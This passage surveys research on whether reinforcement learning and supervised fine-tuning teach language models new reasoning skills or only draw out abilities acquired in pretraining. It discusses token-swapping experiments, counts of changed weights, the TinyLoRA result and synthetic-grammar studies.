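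In Zhang and colleagues' test, power sampling improved three base models on MATH500 by 2.35 to 3.50 points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. These gains are not directly comparable to the 25 points that Karan and Du reported, because 0.6 is already a fairly low temperature. Measured against low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's gains on MATH500 were three to eight points. On AIME, the method's sixteen blocks had to cover up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, so each token got fewer revisions, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

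The researchers then combined the two models. Both read the same unfinished answer, and each identifies its most probable next token. If the tokens differ, the program uses the RL model's. If they agree, it draws a token from the base model in the ordinary way. The combined system scored 18.44%. Zhang and colleagues define recovery as the share of the RL model's gain that a method reproduces:

Recovery = (method − base) / (RL − base) = (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 8.44 / 9.32

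The recovery was 90.5% when calculated from unrounded scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. Only about 4.0% of the tokens came from the RL model. On MATH500, the recovery ranged from 86.5% to 106.6% across three model pairs, including one from the Llama family.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had found much the same with the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They replaced the base model's tokens with the RL model's only where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer (3.86%) raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching one RL model. Matching a stronger RL model, at 44%, took about 280 replacements per answer (7.8%). SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

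### The opening word

Every answer from Zhang and colleagues' combined system began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. When they forced the base model to begin with this word and gave it no other help, it scored 13.23%, a recovery of 35%. Forcing "Alright, I", which is even closer to the RL model's usual opening, gave only 11.61%, a recovery of 17%. The base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.26% across runs, so the 35% is approximate.

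Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got a much larger effect by fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response. They searched the two-token openings the model was already likely to write and chose the one after which its sampled answers agreed with each other most, a method that requires no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL version. "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL version. Reinforcement learning also made these openings more likely, raising their probability from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen.

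Zhang and colleagues may have recovered so much less because their RL models were trained differently. They trained for 460 steps, while Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps on a different set of problems, the MATH dataset. With longer or more varied training, a model may learn choices that no opening can supply. The base models and length limits also differed. Harder problems don't explain the gap, because the opening also brought Qwen3-14B to its RL version's level on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

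"Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, but another word can serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Beginning an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The opening word triggers a way of working that the model learned before reinforcement learning. The model learned it partly from examples of reasoning, so this "base model" was not trained only on ordinary text.

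### From few tokens to "superficial"

The RL model can determine the course of an answer even though the base model writes 96% of it. The combined system's answers average 6,217 tokens, so the RL model chooses about 250 tokens per answer, each after reading everything written so far. The base model's large share of a nearly equally good answer therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning changes very little.

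The text the base model writes also depends on the borrowed tokens. On its own, the model writes about 3,248 tokens per answer, roughly half as many as either the combined system or the RL model. Each borrowed token becomes part of its input and can lead it to check a result or set up the problem differently. In one successful answer, the base model had just added 404 and 405 when the RL model supplied "Wait", which was followed by a question about whether some cases had been counted twice. Zhang and colleagues write that "sparse" describes the number of borrowed tokens, not the extent of their effect.

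Meng and colleagues also ran the replacement in reverse. When the RL model wrote the answer and the base model supplied about 29 tokens, accuracy fell from about 25% to the base model's 8%. Both experiments show that long reasoning is sensitive to a small number of choices. The base model's improvement after a few token changes does not prove that the RL model learned little, since a few changes can also make the RL model much worse.

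The chess objection therefore matters more for reasoning than it did for chat. If the RL model's choices followed a simple pattern, a short list of rules should reproduce them, as three rules partly did for following instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried rules based on the RL model's most noticeable habit, which is pausing to reconsider. Forcing "Wait" when the base model began a new section after a formula lowered accuracy from 10.00% to 4.48%, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.26%. In a sample of successful answers, pause and opening words made up only 2.6% of the borrowed tokens, while 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording with no obvious pattern.

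The base model's own uncertainty predicts very well where the two models' probabilities differ most, but knowing where to intervene is not enough. When the program used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same "Alright" opening, accuracy was 14.74%, compared with 18.44% when it used the RL model's tokens. The hard part is choosing the right token, and only a trained model could do that in these experiments. The failed rules were crude, though, and a better set might recover more.

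However, RL models rarely pick tokens that their base models rank low. Meng and colleagues found that, at the positions where an RL model and its base model differed most, more than 80% of the RL models' first choices were among the base model's top three. They concluded that the base model could already access the better lines of reasoning. That is plausible for any single step, but a model that could take each step might almost never take all of them in one answer.

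Results from sampling many answers are another reason not to equate the RL model's choices with what the base model already does. At 256 attempts per problem, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. The combined system solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is probably real, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The RL model's choices seem to help on problems that the RL model misses, perhaps because the combined system keeps more of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning. The system also had to run both models at every step.

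The best reply to the chess objection would be to show that a model can learn the right choices with little computation. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models only at the points where the models were uncertain, using the models' own answers, and matched or exceeded RL-trained versions on mathematics with a small fraction of the computation. They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among things the model can already do and doesn't teach it new ones. Their result is better evidence for elicitation than a count of changed tokens, because it concerns how hard the changes are to learn. But their method still changes the weights, and it teaches the model which step to take when several look plausible. Few people would call that a format, and in mathematics it is a large part of being able to solve a problem.

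## Changes in weights and internal features

Tests of a model's output can't always show whether training added or removed an ability or only changed whether the model uses it. To help tell these cases apart, researchers compare the weights before and after training, read intermediate results from the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), and switch off components to see what the model can no longer do.

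When a small internal change produces a large improvement, most of what the improvement depends on must have been in the model already, but the model may still have been unable to do the task. Similarly, a computer program with one wrong character may fail on every input until someone corrects it, even though the rest of the code was already written.

### Wrappers over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. They wrote some abilities directly into a model's weights with a compiler and taught others by pretraining on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, that letter was almost always *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned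 the model to count *b*, sometimes using only strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*.

A model can get such strings right by counting the *a*s and adding one. The fine-tuned models seem to have done this, since they failed on strings without the pattern. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*s. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of *a*s from the activations. Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around an ability it had left in place.

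They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. They first trained a model to stop writing plot twists, which left twists in 12% of its stories. When they trained it to write twists again, the share rose to 56% in 30 steps. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

Because the researchers knew what each model had learned in pretraining, they could check whether an ability survived, which nobody could do for a commercial chatbot. But the design also makes wrappers more likely, because it lets the model use an old ability as a shortcut. When the shortcut worked for only some of the strings and the learning rate was higher, even a model that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining learned to count it properly. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a new skill in these experiments, although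 the model often didn't need one.

### Retraining only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* applies a related idea to real chat models. Most of a language model's layers combine information from the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix, W, to get a score for each possible next token. The researchers define knowledge as superficial if a base model can acquire it when only W is retrained. Such training can change which words the model picks, but not how it relates one part of the text to another.

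They froze the rest of a Llama-2 base model and added an adjustment to the output layer, so that the next-token scores became (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the official chat version, and used no outside answers, to keep ΔW from learning anything the chat model had not. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, and scores for toxic text and unsafe answers (lower is better for these two).

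| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxicity | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer was enough for safety and detoxification, but on average it recovered only 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the new layer removed nearly all the difference. Later tokens were harder to match. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The base model adds the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it begins with "To find" and works out the cost of each kind correctly, but then adds $204,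 $160 and $330 to get $894, which is $200 too much. The chat model gets the sum right.

Fine-tuning the 7B base model on LIMA's examples made it less safe, raising the score for unsafe answers from 0.66 to 0.84. LIMA's data contains few refusals, so it probably taught the model mainly to comply. A little further fine-tuning can also remove safety training. When the researchers attached their output layer to a chat model that had lost its safety training this way, they recovered 88% of the effect, which fits the idea of a wrapper.

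The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. The new output layer nearly quadrupled the 7B model's score, so by this definition writing out a solution in steps is largely superficial. The remaining gap shows that changing the output layer, a somewhat arbitrary boundary for what counts as superficial, can't reproduce everything the chat model does. But the rest of the chat model's ability isn't necessarily new, because post-training may have changed the earlier layers only enough to make better use of arithmetic skills the base model already had.

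### Counting changed weights

Much of the discussion of reinforcement learning has been about how many weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

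The changed weights were spread over nearly every part of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a training run with all the other weights frozen. The resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the model from the full run, so training evidently didn't need to change the frozen weights. They knew which weights to freeze only because they had already completed the full run.

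The researchers think so few weights change mainly because the model trains on text it already finds likely. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. If they are right, the pattern comes from the training data and isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

Rounding also hides many changes. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, yet about 99% are unchanged after rounding. The rounded value changes only when a weight moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step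 in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a more precise number format and found that the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. The number of changed weights also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the training signal into weight changes. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed about 10% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's weights with the usual optimizer and 0.01% with a simpler one, although the simpler one gave competitive results. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned, since it can vary a thousandfold between similarly good models.

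The difference from SFT still seems to be real. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from versions of ProRL, the subject of the best-known claim that reinforcement learning taught a model something new. Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding fully explains the unchanged weights, because training software keeps a more precise running total in which small changes can add up. They also found that different runs from the same starting model tend to change the same regions.

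Different runs may still learn different things. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared how two models had changed at each layer and found the changes nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated.

### Training 13 parameters

It is more informative to limit the change before training begins. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method called TinyLoRA. It freezes a model's weights and adds an adjustment to each weight matrix W:

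W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

The program computes U, Σ and V from W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, and many weight matrices can share the same values. Training a model with billions of weights may therefore involve learning only a handful of numbers.

With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. But elsewhere in the paper the untrained model scores 88.2%, which would leave a gain of only about three points, so GSM8K isn't a convincing test. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks are more informative, although Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from another team's work.

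| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not given |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

For the Instruct model, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 produced 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters produced only 29% of the gain, and even 100,000 produced only four fifths. The Instruct model had already been through post-training, which may have made some of the necessary changes in advance.

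At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes, enough for about 26 letters. This strengthens the argument from training on one example, where the model could still have learned a lot from its many graded attempts. Here, everything it gains from those attempts, however many there are, has to fit into 26 bytes. A textbook method of any real length would not fit, so the mathematics must have come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

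They also suggest why SFT does worse with so few parameters. A written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is right, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, but that bit concerns only success. On this account, SFT needs a larger update partly because it teaches more incidental detail, so a larger update doesn't mean that it teaches more reasoning.

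The result varies between models. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had more existing ability to elicit. All the tests were in mathematics.

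### Small updates with large effects

There is good evidence that changing a few parameters can change a model's behaviour a lot. In the counting experiments, a handful of neurons determined which letter a model counted. *RL's Razor* tested whether the size of a weight change predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier skills. On a small image task, three measures of size explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved explained 96%. In the paper's larger experiments, too, some models kept their earlier skills after large weight changes, and others forgot after small ones.

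The location of weight changes is no better a guide than their number to whether training is superficial. Under the definition used in the study of chat models, retraining the output layer of Llama-2-7B is superficial, even though that layer has about 131 million weights. By the same definition, the effect of TinyLoRA's 13 parameters would be deep, because they affect layers throughout the model.

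The objection therefore defeats any argument that reinforcement learning does little because most weights stay the same. It is weaker against the TinyLoRA result, which limits how much information training could have added and does not depend on how much behaviour changed. But that limit applies only to the finished update. A model may contain everything it needs for a task and still need a lot of training before it can do it. Finding the right 26 bytes took some 90,000 graded attempts, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes through about 7,500 problems.

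### Features during reinforcement learning

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to track a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model through 600 steps of GRPO. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a line break. The researchers trained one autoencoder on activations from every stage of training and then froze it, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

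Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded mostly to paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and mathematical markup, while those that weakened responded more to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, similar to how format errors level off first in SFT.

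To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the activations of the untrained model. They scored answers both strictly, requiring the format rewarded in training, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Before training, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
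| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in the strict score. The lenient scores are too close to tell apart, so the short run seems to have taught the model mainly how to present its answers.

Training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate had a larger effect, raising the strict score to 40.8% and the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers interpret the increase in the lenient score as a modest gain in reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 120 problems, so some of that 11-point increase may be due to chance. Their finding that the base model could already solve all 29 newly solved problems, given enough attempts, came from a different Qwen model specialized for mathematics.

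A few worked examples in the prompt could give a base model some of the gains it would get from reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the examples raised the model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0%. On MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore matched nearly all of the gain from training on the easier GSM8K problems, but only about a third of it on the harder MATH-500 problems.

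The researchers also qualify their account of elicitation. When they switched off a small set of arithmetic-related features in the trained model, its lenient GSM8K score fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model recovered only about six points of a 34-point gain. These features became less active as the base model wrote but stayed active in the trained model. Training had improved the model's ability to keep existing features active through a long solution, and a fixed change to the activations couldn't replace that ability.

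The autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that half. The main measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its solution. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which trained small models to play tic-tac-toe, has the same limitation and acknowledges that it could miss mechanisms that form while a model is reasoning. It found that reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but changed which features dominated the middle layers.

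*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that models use before and after reasoning training. Some heads were active only after this training, and the researchers tested their importance by setting the output of five to ten of them to zero. They concluded that post-training fundamentally reshapes a model's internal workings. But post-training only adjusts heads the model already has. A newly active head could be performing an operation it learned in post-training, or one it learned in pretraining but seldom used on reasoning problems.

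## Models whose pretraining data is fully known

Researchers would have to know what a model learned in pretraining to tell whether a newly active component performs a new operation. Developers rarely publish the training text, and even when they do, it is hard to search trillions of tokens for examples of a particular way of reasoning. For most models, researchers therefore can't tell whether the pretraining text contained no examples of an ability that appears after post-training, a few, or many.

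The lack of information about pretraining data affects both debates. Zhou and colleagues inferred from 30 dialogues that LLaMA had learned to converse in pretraining, but they didn't count the conversations in its training text. Many of the later experiments used Qwen models, whose developer has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code it trained them on. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) calls reliance on such models a major confounder. Without the data, nobody can check Lambert's assumption that a seemingly new skill had appeared in pretraining.

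*Olmo 3* (2025) offers a partial remedy by publishing an open model's training data and removing problems that overlap with it from the reinforcement learning set. This keeps the model from reciting answers from that data, but doesn't show which methods it has learned.

A stricter remedy, which Jain and colleagues had used to study fine-tuning, is to train a small model from scratch on artificial data. The researchers then know every rule and example, can leave out an ability on purpose, and can use a program to check each step of an answer. These experiments are less realistic because the model is trained only on artificial data, and its problems involve far fewer kinds of step than ordinary mathematics. They can show that reinforcement learning can build something new, but not how often it does so in a commercial model.

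### Shortcuts in an artificial grammar

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model with roughly 40 million parameters to rewrite strings of letters. A rule might let the letter *b* expand into *dff*, or *dff* contract back into *b*. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of 5 to 50 steps, and each step applied one rule once.

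For post-training, a program expanded a single letter into a longer string, and the model had to contract it back within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, at difficulty 3 two steps, and so on up to difficulty 5. During GRPO, an answer earned a reward if each step began where the previous one ended and the last letter was right, even if some steps broke the rules.

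The researchers sorted the contractions into four kinds. The examples assume rules that contract *dff* to *b*, *ae* to *c*, and *bc* to *a*.

| Kind of step | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | Applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Contracts ae to c and then bc to a, without writing bc |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Applies two independent rules at once |
| Spurious | dff → a | Breaks the rules |

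The pretraining data contained only primitive steps, and at first the model's successful answers consisted mostly of these. Macro steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered primitive steps. Parallel steps came later. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier in training, so they weren't isolated lucky guesses.

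Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 test problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2 and one at difficulty 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these two levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on difficulties 1 to 3.

The zeros are partly due to the token limit, which at those levels rules out any solution that applies one rule at a time. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the problems that way. Reinforcement learning added the shortcuts it lacked.

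Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which also samples several answers to each problem but trains the model to imitate only the correct ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it, especially on the hardest problems. Both methods led the model to try many shortcuts, but most of those it tried after rejection fine-tuning broke the rules.

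The researchers explain the difference by the use GRPO makes of failed answers. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem are correct, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the incorrect ones. Leaving aside clipping and other details, GRPO makes the step more likely if the following quantity is positive and less likely if it is negative:

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

For example, suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in one correct answer and both incorrect ones. The fraction of correct answers containing the step minus the fraction of incorrect answers containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the correct answers, so it trains the model to copy the step. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which helps explain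 why imitation does well early on.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining text. When the text gave contractions no extra weight, reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros. Raising the weight made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate these two effects, the researchers generated a text with about as many contractions as one of the more successful versions, but with fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it still produced few macros. It evidently had to train on contractions in sequence, not just learn each rule. Reinforcement learning therefore built the macros from what pretraining had shown the model about how one contraction leads to another.

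### Steps and complete solutions

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring two properties of a model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is the model's chance of producing a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, which Qu estimates with pass@k. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each step of a solution when told which step to take and given the correct starting point. Qu measures coverage by the success rate of the weakest step, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

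If a model can reliably perform the individual steps and often completes full solutions, reinforcement learning only has to make those solutions more common. If it can perform the steps but almost never completes a solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't perform the steps, it probably needs more teaching before reinforcement learning. If it completes full solutions but fails on the individual steps, there is probably a mistake in the measurement, such as the wrong list of steps.

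Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, F turns 52718 into 27185, and G then turns 27185 into 57185. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small existing models on F alone or on both operations separately, and gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of combined problems. Qu then trained all of them with GRPO. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

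| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

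The models trained on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of the 150 combined problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. Gemma improved a great deal, and Qu found that before GRPO it could already solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes seem to have been enough for learning to begin.

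The third row of results doesn't fit the framework as well. These models had seen G only inside combined problems and scored about zero when asked to perform it alone, so by Qu's measure they lacked a necessary step. Yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved with GRPO. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does. The experiments give firmer evidence that a model can perform every step perfectly and still produce no complete solution for reinforcement learning to build on.

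Qu concludes that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities, and that it is better to ask what post-training can do for a model with a given starting ability on a given task. A dependence on starting ability would explain why Yue and colleagues found little new on familiar mathematics while ProRL did best on unusual puzzles. Researchers can still disagree about when a model "has" an ability, because they have to choose how many attempts to allow and what success rate counts as high. But they can state those choices before training and let others check their predictions.

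### Combining skills and learning new ones

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. On new problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains.

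They also measured how much relevant data pretraining has to include for reinforcement learning to extend a skill. In one experiment, the pretraining data included a certain kind of story only in two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skill to 20-operation problems with that kind of story if the two-operation problems made up 1% of the data, but not if they made up 0.1%.

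*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) objects that the "new skills" in such studies are often just longer chains of the same few operations. Combining different skills seems to be harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports better results for programs that simulate moving objects. Success on unseen combinations of skills rose from almost zero to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on problems that required an entirely different kind of solution.

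Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that reinforcement learning produced no new strategies. They trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems in an unfamiliar number system. One version worked forward from the start, one worked backward from the result, and one chose between the two methods at random. There were two types of problem, and each method suited one of them. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the version that knew both methods from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned when to use each. The version that knew only the forward method went from 57.0% to 58.3%.

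Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained several problems together, so that each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning helped with chains of three to five problems if the model had already seen chains of two, but not if it had seen only single problems. This result conflicts less with the grammar study than it seems to, because the grammar model also needed to see steps in sequence before it could learn macros.

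### The 2023 hypothesis and missing wholes

The macros in the grammar experiment fit neither half of the 2023 hypothesis. They can't be a format that post-training selected from the pretraining text, because that text contained no macros. It is also hard to argue that the pretrained model could already solve the hardest problems under the token limit, since it failed each one 1,024 times. Pretraining had supplied the parts of a solution but not a working solution, a case the hypothesis as worded did not cover.

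A supporter could point out that Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and were discussing chat assistants, which may seldom need to assemble anything as new as the macros. This is a better defence than arguing that the rules are the real capability and the macros only a more efficient way to use them. By that argument, a model would already have any ability that someone could assemble from things it knows, just as a student who has learned the axioms of geometry could already prove all of its theorems.

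Qu's results also weaken the argument from small datasets. After separate training on F and G, Gemma failed the combined problems in all 9,600 attempts. After training on another 300 examples, and before any reinforcement learning, it solved 96.0% of them on a single try. LIMO and s1 treat improvements of this kind as evidence that the ability was already present. But only the separate skills were clearly present in Gemma, so a few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to combine them. Alternatively, training on separate operations may have taught Gemma not to mix them, and the examples may only have reversed that effect.

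### From small models to large ones

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested their main result on Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger, by having it simplify logic circuits. They replaced the logic gates' names with meaningless symbols and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. Under a limit of 128 tokens, this model rarely solved circuits that required a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and it used at least one valid macro every time.

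Qwen3-4B also applied one shortcut that its training had never required, correctly in seven of nine cases. It never used a second shortcut, which had a different structure, in the 11 circuits where that one would have helped. Using a larger model made the result more realistic, but the researchers no longer knew what was in the pretraining data. That data probably included many derivations in which the writer skips steps, and renaming the gates would not remove a tendency to skip steps that Qwen had learned from them.

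Reinforcement learning can favour different styles of solution in models of different sizes, so results from a small model may not predict those from a larger one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of solutions written in code and in ordinary language. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model wrote almost all its solutions in one style of code. The larger model came to favour ordinary language, although it had used this least often at the start and had been more accurate with code.

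In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a known corpus of 50 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that SFT causes reinforcement learning to narrow a model's range. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in models that had no SFT stage. Some of their base models also needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained versions, so pass@32 may miss some narrowing.

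In the same study, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning on the harder MATH problems much more than quadrupling the model's size did. The contents of the pretraining data may therefore matter more than model size, at least for models of up to 4 billion parameters.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. It trained models on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, this mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves. A move with a probability just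 below 5% was hardly absent before reinforcement learning, since the model would play it about once in 20 attempts.

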